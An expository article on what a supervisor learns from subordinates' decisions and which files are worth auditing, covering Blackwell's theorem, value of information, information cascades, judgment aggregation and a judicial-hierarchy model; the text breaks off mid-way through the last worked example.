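# Auditing the evidence behind delegated decisions: what a supervisor learns and which cases are worth reviewing

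## What does a supervisor see, and what does an audit add?

Many organisations leave decisions to people who can see the facts of a case, and pass only the decision to those above them. A bank's head office learns which loans a branch approved, and an appeals court learns who won at trial. A supervisor can usually request the file, but reading it takes time and money, so most files go unread. Statisticians, economists and political scientists have all studied how much a supervisor can learn from the decisions alone and which files are worth reading.

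A supervisor delegates decisions to a subordinate. Economists call them the principal and the agent, and either may be a person, a court, an office or a computer system. An audit, financial or otherwise, means spending resources to see the evidence behind one particular decision.

### The order of events

Each case begins with a state, an unknown fact that settles which decision would be right. For a loan, the state might be whether the applicant is a sound borrower. The subordinate sees only evidence about the state, such as pay slips and a credit history, decides whether to approve or refuse the loan, and sends the decision to the supervisor without reasons. The supervisor can then pay a cost c to see the evidence before choosing what to do, typically whether to let the decision stand or overturn it. A later result, such as whether the borrower repays, may also provide information, but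 often too late for the case at hand.

An audit in this sense reveals only what the subordinate knew. If the applicant forged the pay slips, the supervisor reads the same forgeries the subordinate read.

The supervisor learns from a decision or a file by Bayesian updating. The supervisor starts with a probability for each possible state and multiplies it by the probability of seeing the new signal in that state. Each product is then divided by the sum of all the products, which gives updated probabilities that add up to one.

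To learn from a decision, the supervisor also needs some idea of how the subordinate decides. If an officer refuses nearly everybody, the supervisor learns very little about an applicant from a refusal.

### Why a decision cannot tell more than the evidence

In David Blackwell's general theory of comparing information sources, an "experiment" is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the state, so a file and a stream of decisions are both experiments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopts a demanding definition of "more informative" from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every possible decision problem, a person who sees A can do at least as well as a person who sees B. The paper compares this with a more mechanical relation, now called garbling. B is a garbling of A if someone who saw only A's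 signal could produce B's signal from it by a fixed procedure, which may be random, without looking at the state again.

Blackwell proved that if B is a garbling of A, then A is more informative than B. In 1951 the converse was proved only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that removed that restriction. By this result, now called Blackwell's theorem, one experiment yields a higher value than another in all decision problems exactly when the second is the first with noise added (*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026).

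A supervisor who has the file can choose at least as well as one who sees only the subordinate's decision. The subordinate follows a procedure that turns evidence into a decision, and Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that any such procedure is a garbling of the signal it starts from. The supervisor could run the same procedure on the file, including any randomness from coin tosses or moods, and reach a decision that tracks the state just as well as the subordinate's.

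The reverse usually fails. A numerical example in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* can be applied to an officer who sees evidence of three grades. The probabilities of high, middle and low grades are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the good state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the bad state. If the officer approves the high grade, refuses the low one and tosses a coin for the middle one, 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones are approved. If the two states were equally likely at the start, an approval leaves the supervisor 75% sure that the state is good, whereas seeing a high grade would have made the supervisor 86% sure. The supervisor cannot recover that difference by processing the approvals further.

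All this assumes that the decision depends only on the evidence the audit would show. If an officer met the applicant and formed an impression that isn't in the file, the decision may reflect some of that extra evidence, so the supervisor should keep the decision in mind while reading the file.

The word "garbling" can also mislead, because a signal that ranks below another in Blackwell's order may still add information to it. Liang gives the example of two noisy measurements of one quantity, the second noisier than the first. The second ranks lower, but if the errors are independent, reading both is more informative than reading the first alone. Similarly, a weaker appraiser who inspected the house separately can still add information. A decision worked out from the file, however, adds nothing once the supervisor has read the file.

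A decision tells the supervisor as much as the file behind it if both lead to the same probabilities for the state, even if the supervisor can't reconstruct the file. Blackwell showed in 1951 that an observation can be reduced to the relative likelihoods of the states without losing information. QuantEcon adds that two sources that produce the same distribution of updated beliefs lead every Bayesian to identical decisions, however different the raw signals look. So nothing is lost if all the files behind a given decision point to the same probabilities. That will be rare when there are only two possible decisions and a wide variety of files.

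### What an audit is worth

Blackwell's order puts the file at or above the decision, but it gives no amount, and it is silent on most comparisons between one file and another. (Liang calls it a strong condition that signals generally won't meet.) For an amount one needs the supervisor's payoffs. Write s for the state, e for the evidence, d for the decision, a for the supervisor's own choice and u(a, s) for the payoff. The value of an audit after decision d is

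V(d) = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | e) | d ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s) | d)

The first term is the expected payoff, given decision d, if the supervisor reads the evidence and then makes the best choice. The second is the expected payoff if the supervisor makes the best choice knowing only d. The supervisor should audit when V(d) exceeds c.

Liang gives this formula for someone who starts with no signal. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) studies a buyer who already owns one signal and is considering another, which is closer to the supervisor's position. Subtracting c from V also requires both to be in the same unit. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes an older monetary measure, which suits a decision maker indifferent to risk, from two others, the gain in expected utility and the most one should pay for the information. These measures can differ for a supervisor who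 cares about risk.

V is never negative. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Savage in 1954 and Hosiasson in 1931 to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. For each possible finding k and each choice a, let g(k, a) be the expected payoff of a given k, multiplied by the probability of k. A supervisor who reads first can pick the best a for each k, so their expected payoff is the largest g(k, a) for each k, summed over all k. Without reading, they must use the same a for every k, and the most they can expect is the largest sum that any single a gives. This is never more than the payoff from reading first. Good's theorem covers free observations in general, and Good also argued that consulting a record one already has counts as an observation, which is very nearly what an audit is.

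Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the state or the options, and the person must expect to update properly and then act on what they find. The first assumption holds for a closed file, but it is less likely to hold if subordinates know that somebody will be looking.

Skyrms also notes that free information is worth nothing when every finding would lead to the same act, or when one is already certain what the finding will be. This is the reason to distinguish informative audits from consequential ones. An audit is informative if it would change the supervisor's beliefs, and consequential if some possible finding would change what the supervisor does. An audit can be informative without being consequential, and then it isn't worth doing for the current case alone.

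A proof in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that information has zero value exactly when a choice that was best beforehand is still among the best after every finding, even if other choices tie with it. Torsell's claim that information has positive value unless the set of best choices is identical after every finding is therefore slightly too strong.

### An example with two tests

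Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad. An officer sees the results of two independent tests, each right 80% of the time, and approves only if the applicant passes both. The supervisor knows this rule.

Both tests show a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the good state and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the bad state. Averaging the two gives 0.34, the share of all cases with two passes. Good cases make up 0.32 of that 0.34, or 94%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

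| Test record in the file | Share of all cases | Probability that the state is good | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.34 | 0.94 | Approve |
| One pass, one fail | 0.32 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Two fails | 0.34 | 0.06 | Refuse |

Only a file with two passes leads to approval, so after an approval the supervisor already knows what the file contains. V is therefore zero, however harmful the errors are.

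Refusals make up 0.66 of all cases. A refused applicant has a mixed record with probability 0.32 / 0.66 = 0.485 and two fails with probability 0.515. Good applicants who are refused make up 0.18 of all cases, so a refused applicant is good with probability 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.273.

Let both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. Without an audit, letting the refusal stand has an expected loss of 0.273 and overturning it has an expected loss of 0.727, so the supervisor lets it stand. If the supervisor reads the file and finds a mixed record, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. If the file shows two fails, letting the refusal stand has an expected loss of 0.059. The average loss with the audit is 0.485 × 0.5 + 0.515 × 0.059 = 0.273, the same as without it, so V is zero. The audit is informative, since it moves the probability of a good state from 0.27 to either 0.50 or 0.06, but neither finding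 makes overturning the better choice. Liang sets a similar exercise with tests that are right three-quarters of the time, in which a second independent test is worth nothing to someone who has the first if both errors carry the same loss.

Now let a wrongful refusal cost 2 and a wrongful approval 1.

- With no audit, letting the refusal stand costs 2 × 0.273 = 0.545, and overturning it costs 0.727. The supervisor lets it stand.
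- If the file shows a mixed record, letting the refusal stand costs 2 × 0.5 = 1, and overturning it costs 0.5. The supervisor overturns.
- If the file shows two fails, letting the refusal stand costs 2 × 0.059 = 0.118, and overturning it costs 0.941. The supervisor lets it stand.

The average cost with an audit is 0.485 × 0.5 + 0.515 × 0.118 = 0.303, so V = 0.545 − 0.303 = 0.242. Multiplying the 0.485 chance of finding a mixed record by the 0.5 saved by overturning in that case gives the same number. The supervisor should read every refused file if reading one costs less than about 0.24, and none if it costs more.

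The audit's value rises with the stakes to a peak of about 0.40, where the loss from a wrongful refusal is 2⅔ and a supervisor without the file would be indifferent between the two choices. At higher losses, the supervisor would overturn every refusal without reading the file, and the audit helps only by catching the double failures. Its value is back to zero by the time the loss reaches 16.

The 0.24 depends on the supervisor and the officer disagreeing about a mixed record, which the supervisor would approve and the officer refuses. This makes the officer a biased subordinate, meaning one who would sometimes decide differently from the supervisor on the same evidence. The bias could come from a preference for caution or from an old instruction. If the officer had used the supervisor's cutoff, V would be zero in every case.

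### Learning and discipline

The main reason to audit a subordinate you agree with is that the file can matter beyond its own case. The supervisor may learn from it that a rule works badly for some class of applicants, and can then change the rule. The formula covers this if *a* includes those later choices as well as the decision on this application. Auditing for learning means auditing to make better choices, now or later.

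The other purpose of an audit is discipline, which means getting subordinates to decide differently because they expect to be audited. This benefit arises before anyone reviews a case and extends to cases that nobody reviews. Research on courts, the best-studied case, divides along similar lines. *The Judicial Hierarchy* (Kastellec, 2017) contrasts "team" models, where all judges want the same outcomes and errors come from poor information, with "agency" models, where lower judges may knowingly apply a rule they prefer instead of the higher court's.

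Which cases are worth reviewing depends on whether the supervisor wants to learn from the evidence or discipline subordinates. For learning, the best candidates are cases where the evidence could plausibly change a choice. For discipline, they are cases where a subordinate would be most tempted to depart from the supervisor's wishes, and the decision itself often helps identify them. In Spitzer and Talley's model in *Judicial Auditing* (2000), review aimed at imprecision tends to be evenhanded between the possible decisions, while review aimed at ideological bias tends to depend on which way the lower body decided. The right way to rank evidence can also depend on the purpose. Blackwell's order is the right one for drawing inferences, but *Elicitability* (2025) uses experiments to create incentives, which requires other comparisons.

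In the earlier example, the officer has two tests and a wrongful refusal carries a loss of 2. If the officer hates being overturned and the supervisor audits enough refusals, the officer starts approving the mixed records. Every refusal then means two fails, and V is zero for all of them, so a supervisor who followed the one-case formula would stop reviewing them. But the average loss from errors has fallen from 0.38 per case with no audits to 0.22, and it would presumably rise again once the officer noticed that the reviews had stopped.

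## How much of the evidence is lost when only decisions are passed up?

The officer in the two-test example handled only three kinds of file, so the supervisor could list what each decision left out. Most evidence, such as a credit score or an estimate of damages, can fall anywhere on a scale, but the subordinate reports only a yes or a no. Blackwell's theorem ranks the file as more informative than the decision but doesn't measure the difference. When the evidence follows a normal distribution, a simple formula gives the loss.

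### One officer and one cutoff

Suppose the credit scores of a branch's applicants are normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation σ. Head office knows σ and wants to learn θ from the branch's decisions. The officer approves everyone who scores above a cutoff c. Let z = (c − θ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the cutoff exceeds the mean. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) the area under it to the left of z, which is the share of applicants the officer refuses.

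Statisticians measure what an observation adds to an estimate by its Fisher information. With many independent observations, the best estimate of θ has a variance of about one divided by their total Fisher information. A single score carries 1/σ². For a yes-or-no decision, one takes the rate at which the probability of a yes rises with θ, squares it, and divides by the probability of a yes times the probability of a no. The rate here is φ(z)/σ, so a decision keeps this share of the information in the score:

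φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

| Distance from mean to cutoff, in standard deviations | Share of cases with the commoner decision | Share of information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

A hundred decisions from a branch that approves half its applicants provide about as much information about θ as 64 files. This falls to about 13 files if the branch approves 97.7% of applicants.

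The 64% at the centre is 2/π, rounded, and no yes-or-no rule can do better in the long run. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that an estimate based on one-bit messages about normal observations has a long-run variance at least π/2 times that of an estimate based on the full observations, even if each sender sees the earlier messages and moves the cutoff in response.

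Nearly all the information in a routine branch's decisions comes from the less common decision. If the officer approves 97.7% of applicants, the refusals supply 97.7% of the information, because each decision's contribution is proportional to how common the other decision is. But reading the file behind an approval adds about 89% of the information in a fresh score, compared with about 11% for a refusal, because an approval rules out very little, while a refusal already places the score in a narrow band at the bottom. This is information about the average applicant, though. Most of the approved files would show a score comfortably above the cutoff, so the supervisor would learn from reading them but find no reason to overturn the approval.

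The formula assumes that head office knows the cutoff. If it doesn't, it can't learn θ from decisions alone, however many it sees. An approval rate of 97.7% only tells head office that z is −2, which is consistent with either a strict officer with excellent applicants or a lax officer with poor ones. Reading even a few files would help head office distinguish between the two.

### Evidence that matters only in combination

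One officer's decisions carry at least a little information as long as the officer sometimes refuses, but two subordinates can report honestly and convey nothing. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which two people each see a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the unknown quantity depends on whether the bits match. Whichever bit a person sees, the other person's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each person therefore reports a 50% chance of a match, even though the two bits together would show whether they match.

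Similarly, one clerk in a purchasing department might see an invoice for 500 units while another counts 400 in the warehouse. Neither number looks odd by itself, so both clerks approve their part of the transaction.

A supervisor who values audits one at a time will mistakenly read neither file, because reading either bit alone leaves the probability of a match at 50%, so V is zero for each file. Reading both would remove a 50% chance of error.

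Frongillo and colleagues call such pieces of evidence complements, because each is worth more to someone who already has the other. If each is worth less to such a person, they are substitutes. Worth is measured by the fall in expected squared error. In the matching-bits case, learning one bit gives a fall of 0 for a person who knows nothing else and 1/4 for a person who already has the other bit. Their main theorem concerns two people who exchange messages until their estimates are close. If the evidence consists of substitutes, and still does after any partial exchange of information, then both estimates are also close to what the two would believe if they pooled everything. Without that condition, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Reaching agreement also takes little communication. An earlier result by Scott Aaronson, which Frongillo and colleagues build on, shows that the number of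 bits two people need to exchange to nearly agree doesn't depend on how much each of them knows.

An older result suggests that total loss of evidence is unusual. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two people who start from the same prior and take turns announcing their probabilities, updating as they go. If each has finitely many possible observations, they always end up agreeing, though they may first repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds. They may also agree on a different answer from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence, but in almost every set-up, one exchange of exact probabilities is enough to reach the pooled answer.

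A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong uses dice to show that a stated probability can reveal all of a person's evidence or none of it. Two people each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether their rolls match. Each says the probability is one in six, whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything about the other's roll. If the dice are slightly unfair, with a different chance for each face, from 16.4% to 17.0%, each person's stated probability identifies the face they rolled.

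That rescue depends on people passing up exact probabilities, and subordinates who pass up decisions don't. Asked only whether the rolls are the same or different, each of the two would answer "different" after every possible roll, with fair dice or unfair ones. The loss is total again, and small changes in the dice no longer cure it. (The bits are more delicate. If each bit is a 1 with probability 0.51, a subordinate who sees a 1 will guess "match" and one who sees a 0 will guess "no match", so the guesses reveal both bits. If a "match" decision requires 60% confidence, both subordinates always decline and the guesses reveal nothing.)

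Another example in the review is closer to ordinary committee work. A coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it twice. Two observers each see one flip, picked at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Suppose both report that they are 90% sure the coin favours heads. If they saw the same flip, the correct probability is 90%. If they saw different flips, pooling their evidence gives 99%. Someone who has only the two reports can be just 94% sure. Similarly, a supervisor who receives two recommendations that agree has to open the files to find out whether the second rests on any new evidence.

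### Majorities that contradict each other

Committees and courts often combine several people's views before they pass anything up, and this can lose more evidence. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) uses the example of a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges see the case as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
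|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet the defendant wins two to one if the court counts votes on liability and loses if it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox and pointed out that it can arise in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones.

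Even a unanimous decision can hide majority support for each premise needed for the opposite decision. In an example from List and Pettit (2002), *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote for the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three vote no, although two of the three accept each premise. List and Pettit also prove that no procedure sharing certain undemanding features with majority voting can turn every possible set of rational individual judgments into a complete and consistent collective set.

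Adding probabilities to the judges' table shows how much a supervisor misses. Suppose that each premise is equally likely to be true or false, and that each judge assesses each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. An appeals court that hears only "not liable, by two to one" should think there is a 24% chance that the defendant is liable. If it sees the votes in the table, it should think each premise is 80% likely to be true and liability is therefore 64% likely, so it would overturn the ruling.

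Only about 15% of two-to-one rulings against liability would have this pattern of votes. In those cases, overturning the ruling lowers the chance of error from 64% to 36%. If each error counts as a loss of 1, looking up the votes on the issues therefore lowers the expected loss per two-to-one ruling against liability by about 0.15 × 0.28, or 0.04. The gap is wider for the workers. Under the same assumptions, knowing only that all three voted no leaves a 2% chance that the device meets all three conditions, and knowing their votes on the separate questions raises it to 51%.

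Votes on reasons need not always override votes on the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish judgments, which can be mistaken, from preferences, where each person has the last word. If two of three friends want to eat at a bistro, one for the food and one because it is nearby, nobody needs to ask whether a majority shares either reason. For courts, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) suggested a "metavote", in which the judges discuss and then vote on which method of counting to use in the case. A supervisor trying to learn the state needs to see how the votes fell on each issue as well as on the conclusion, and a note of those votes is much quicker to read than the whole file.

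### Subordinates who watch one another

So far, the subordinates have formed their views separately. When they can see what others decided, they have good reason to take it into account, and their decisions then reveal less about their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of work on the simplest version, in which several people face the same choice in turn. For example, branch managers might each decide whether to take on the same supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each manager has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p, and sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

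1. Ann goes first and has only her own evidence, so she approves if it is favourable and refuses if it isn't. Everyone can read her evidence off her decision.
2. Bob approves if Ann approved and his own evidence is favourable too. If his evidence conflicts with her decision, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two approvals. She knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh anything in her own file, so she approves whatever it contains.
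4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's approval, because she would have approved anyway. He is in exactly the position she was in, and approves too, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob decide differently, their evidence cancels out and Carol decides as if she were first. Economists call the run of uninformative decisions an information cascade. A cascade begins as soon as approvals outnumber refusals by two, or refusals outnumber approvals by two, and this is bound to happen eventually. With p = 0.6, the first two managers start a cascade 76% of the time.

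If each manager alone would decide correctly with probability p, the chance that a cascade settles on the right decision is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.6 this is about 63%, only three percentage points better than a manager deciding alone. If the managers could see each other's evidence, the later ones would almost always be right. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, for every value of p, seeing only decisions gives less than half the improvement that seeing the evidence would.

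A supervisor who sees fifty approvals in a row should be 63% sure that the supplier is good, the same as after the first two. Reading Ann's file adds nothing. Reading the file of Carol, or of anyone after her, adds evidence that no decision reflects. If that evidence is unfavourable, the supervisor's confidence falls to 53%, and a second unfavourable file lowers it to 43%. No single file would change the supervisor's choice, but two together could. As with the matching bits, a supervisor who judges the value of each audit separately would never start auditing.

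Publishing what the audit found has a further benefit. After one unfavourable file becomes public, the next manager's own evidence is enough to decide the case either way, so that manager goes back to using it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. A long run of identical decisions looks well supported but rests on very little evidence, so one more piece of ordinary quality can break it.

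The order of decisions also matters. If the first manager is even slightly better informed than the rest, Bob defers at once and the whole group acts on one person's evidence. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and some US Navy courts still use a similar order. This keeps junior members from simply following senior ones.

Another remedy is to ask for finer reports, because cascades depend on decisions being coarse. If each manager chose a figure on a continuous scale, a small change in evidence would normally shift the figure a little, and later managers could infer the evidence from it. But adding just one option can make decisions reveal less. In an example from the survey, evidence is right 70% of the time, the options are 0 and 1, and people lose the square of the distance between their choice and the truth. The first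 person follows the evidence, at an expected loss of 0.3. If they are also offered ½, they choose it whatever their evidence is, because the loss is only 0.25, and so their choice reveals nothing about the evidence. A form with boxes for "approve", "refuse" and "unsure" could hide evidence from a supervisor in the same way.

It is harder to establish how often real groups fall into cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite patients who refused good donor kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue had refused them. In laboratory experiments, people tend to follow their own evidence more often than the model predicts.

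### Four people who share against any number who watch

In the cascade model, each person receives one piece of evidence and makes one decision. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) prove in *Rational Groupthink* that the loss of evidence largely persists even when people keep learning. In each period of their model, every member of a group receives a new piece of private evidence, makes a decision, and then sees what everyone else decided.

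The theorem needs several assumptions. There are two possible states, and the state never changes. The pieces of evidence are independent given the state, and none is conclusive. People choose from a finite list of decisions, and nobody's payoff depends on what others do. Everyone is a perfect Bayesian. They are also myopic, so they choose what is best for the current period and never decide against their own best guess to draw out information from others.

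A person working alone makes the wrong decision in period t with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r depends on how informative the evidence is. If n people share all their evidence, they collect it n times as fast, and the probability shrinks like e^(−nrt). If they see each other's decisions but not each other's evidence, and the evidence is normally distributed, the probability shrinks no faster than e^(−4rt), however large n is. Harel and colleagues conclude that any number of people watching decisions will eventually make more mistakes than four people who share their evidence, so a group of a hundred passes on at most 4% of its private information in the long run. For other kinds of evidence a different constant replaces the 4, but the limit never grows with the group.

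The proof calculates the probability of one particular failure, in which everyone makes the same wrong decision from the start. Suppose a bad supplier happens to look good to everyone in the first period. A manager who later gets unfavourable evidence has to weigh it against all the other managers' approvals. Each further period without dissent makes those approvals a little more persuasive, so the evidence a manager needs to dissent grows in proportion to time. Private evidence against the supplier grows faster on average, so the consensus eventually breaks, but it can survive a great deal of contrary evidence before then.

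A wrong consensus can survive even when every file contains evidence against it. Harel and colleagues show that if the whole group has been wrong for long enough, each member's own evidence, taken alone, almost certainly points clearly to the right decision. A supervisor who opened one file might still miss the problem, because the supervisor would then know what that manager knows, and that manager still approves. Opening a second file replaces one of the reassuring approvals with the contrary evidence behind it, and after a long wrong consensus this is usually enough to change the supervisor's mind.

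A theorem about the long run may be irrelevant to a group that meets ten times, so Harel and colleagues also study early periods. They divide a fixed total amount of normally distributed evidence per period among more and more people. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will repeat the first-period majority's decision from the second period up to any given later one. The one-bit formula implies that the first-period decisions keep 2/π of that period's evidence, so if the two states were equally likely at the start, the group is right about 79% of the time and stays at that rate. A group that pooled its evidence would be right 84% of the time in the first period and 98% in the fourth.

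People most often question the assumption of myopia, since a far-sighted group might have some members follow their own evidence for the common good. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Huang and others extends the limit to forward-looking people and to networks where not everyone sees everyone else. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is a less realistic assumption, and the paper tests what happens without it.

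### What people did in the laboratory

Agranov and colleagues ran 31 sessions with 606 subjects. A computer picked one of two urns with equal probability, one holding six red balls and four green, the other four red and six green. In each of twenty rounds, subjects guessed the urn's majority colour and then saw a ball drawn from it, which had a 60% chance of being that colour. Subjects were paid for one randomly chosen round, earning $20 if their guess was right and $5 if it was wrong. A table on the screen showed everything they had seen so far, so they didn't have to remember it.

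The main conditions differed only in what subjects could see. In one, each subject saw only their own draws. In the others, subjects in groups of eight also saw the other members' guesses, the other members' draws, or both. The predictions below are for perfect Bayesians in the last round, and the figure for guesses also assumes that players are myopic and know that the others are rational. The last column compares each condition with the one in the row above, averaged over rounds.

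| What subjects saw | Predicted accuracy, round 20 | Observed gain over the row above, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Own draws only | 81% | – |
| Own draws and others' guesses | 90% | 7.6 (1.9) |
| Everyone's draws | Over 99% | 7.8 (2.9) |
| Everyone's draws and guesses | Over 99% | 5.1 (2.8) |

The first two gains are in line with the theory. People learned from guesses alone, and they learned more from seeing the draws behind them. Working out what lies behind seven intertwined sets of guesses is hard, yet by round 13 people learning from guesses were doing better than subjects with only their own draws did in round 20.

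Group size also mattered roughly as Harel and colleagues' theorem suggests. When subjects could see each other's draws and guesses, groups of eight beat groups of four by 6.5 points. When they could see only their own draws and the others' guesses, the difference was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The match is loose because the theorem is about the long run, and the Bayesian prediction for round 20 was still a four-point lead for the larger group.

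The last row of the table shows that subjects did better when they saw the others' guesses as well as all the draws than when they saw the draws alone. This is surprising because the guesses contain no further information about the urn once a subject can see all the draws, so a perfect Bayesian would ignore them. There was also reason to expect real people to do worse with the guesses, either by following the herd or by losing track in a table with twice as many entries.

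This happened because subjects were bad at counting. The right strategy is to name whichever colour has come up more often, but even in the second round, with only eight balls to count, about 16% of subjects didn't. Mistakes were most common when the tally was close. Subjects who saw only the draws then chose the majority colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for subjects who also saw the guesses. When one colour was well ahead, subjects who could see the group's guesses paid almost no attention to them. They used the guesses as a second count of the same balls, mainly when their own count left them unsure.

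Agranov and colleagues fit a simple model to this behaviour. Each subject responds, with some randomness, to the tally of draws and to the last guess of one random other person. In the condition with both draws and guesses, if that person's guess changed from green to red, the subject's chance of guessing red rose by about 31 percentage points, roughly as much as from a one-standard-deviation change in the tally. Some copying helps in this model because another person's errors are partly independent of one's own. If everybody only copied, new draws would not influence the guesses.

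The 5.1-point gain is less certain than the other two. It is less than twice its standard error, and the condition without guesses had only 82 subjects in three sessions, all run online. Half of the sessions with both draws and guesses took place in a laboratory, though Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between online and laboratory sessions in that condition. They also cite experiments with different results. Evdokimov and Garfagnini studied pairs and found no significant differences between information conditions, and in a study by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, people would have done better to ignore their predecessors altogether. Guesses mattered mostly in close cases, and this pattern is more convincing than the average gain because it is hard to explain unless subjects were using the guesses to check their own counts.

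An auditor who sometimes misreads files can use the subordinate's decision as a second reading. Blackwell's theory implies that a decision worked out from the file adds nothing once the auditor has read the file, but that assumes the auditor reads without error. Suppose the auditor and the subordinate each read a file correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong. If the auditor rereads the disputed files with the same accuracy and independently of the earlier readings, the auditor's overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 90%.

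In practice the gain would be smaller, because a file that confuses one reader is likely to confuse the next. The gain also disappears if the auditor looks at the decision first and then finds reasons to agree with it, so it seems better to form a view of the file before checking what the subordinate decided. The subjects in the experiment all wanted to name the right urn, but a biased subordinate's decision partly reflects what the subordinate wants, which makes it a poorer check on the auditor's reading.

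## Which case should be audited when subordinates share the supervisor's aims?

A supervisor who trusts the subordinates' motives may still want to read some of their files, because careful people miss things and very different files can lead to the same decision. Deborah Beim's *Learning in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2017) works out which file to read when the supervisor is the US Supreme Court and the subordinates are the federal appeals courts. In her model, the lower courts share the Supreme Court's aims, and the Supreme Court reviews their decisions to learn which legal rule is best. In an older, disciplinary model by Cameron, Segal and Songer, *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (2000), the higher court instead looks for lower courts that enforce their own preferences.

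### Three doctrines and two courts

The Supreme Court has to choose among three doctrines, or legal rules, for one type of case. A and B are the extremes, say the liberal rule and the conservative one, and M is the moderate rule between them. A strong argument for A exists with probability α, and so does one for B, independently. If only one side has a strong argument, that side's doctrine is right. If both sides have one, or neither does, M is right.

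Two lower courts each hear a case that raises the question. If a strong argument exists, each court finds it with probability q, independently of its other findings and those of the other court. The arguments are hard evidence, so a court can't find one that doesn't exist. Each court then adopts a doctrine.

The Supreme Court sees the two doctrines but not the arguments behind them. It can review one of the two cases at a cost c. It then sees the arguments that the lower court in that case found and imposes a single doctrine on both courts. If it reviews neither case, each court keeps its own doctrine. A small mistake, such as using M where A is right, causes a loss of L in each court that makes it.

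Suppose α is at most one half. A court that finds an argument for A and none for B adopts A. It may have missed an argument for B, but it probably has not. A court that finds both arguments knows that M is right and adopts it. A court that finds neither has no reason to prefer A to B, so it also adopts M, which is never more than one step from the right answer.

The supervisor can therefore infer the evidence behind A or B, because only one kind of file leads to each. M can come from a file with strong arguments for both sides or from an empty one. With α = 0.4 and q = 0.5, each court adopts A 16% of the time, B 16% of the time and M 68% of the time. About one M in seventeen comes from a file with strong arguments for both sides, and the rest come from empty files.

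### What each pair of decisions reveals

The table shows what the Supreme Court can work out from the two decisions at these values of α and q. The gains are relative to leaving both decisions alone, before subtracting c.

| The two decisions | Share of questions | Doctrine most likely to be right | Gain from the best review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A, or B and B | 14% | The one both courts chose (86%) | 0 |
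| M and M | 52% | M (77%) | 0 |
| A and B | 2% | M (100%) | 2L |
| A and M, or B and M | 32% | The extreme one (75%) | 0.75L |

If both courts adopt A, the Supreme Court already knows what is in the two files. There is still a 14% chance that both courts missed a strong argument for B, but then neither file contains it.

After two decisions of M, the Supreme Court doesn't know what the files contain. If it opens one, it has a 4% chance of finding both arguments and becoming certain that M is right. Otherwise it finds an empty file, and its confidence in M falls from 77% to 76%, with A and B at 12% each. The review is informative, but the Court keeps M in either case. Reading both files wouldn't change its decision either, because no M file contains an argument for only one side.

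The most surprising pair of decisions is A from the first court and B from the second. The first court must have found an argument for A and the second an argument for B. Since both arguments exist, M is right and both decisions are wrong, even though each court decided honestly. Leaving both decisions in place causes a loss of 2L, so the Supreme Court should take either case and impose M if c is below 2L. It learns nothing from the file, because the two decisions already show that M is right.

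That leaves A and M. The first court found an argument for A, so the only unknown is whether B has one too. If it does, M is right and the first court is wrong; otherwise, A is right and the second court is wrong. Exactly one court is wrong either way, so doing nothing results in a loss of L.

There are three ways to arrive at this pair. Their relative probabilities, after dropping a factor of 1 − q that they share, are:

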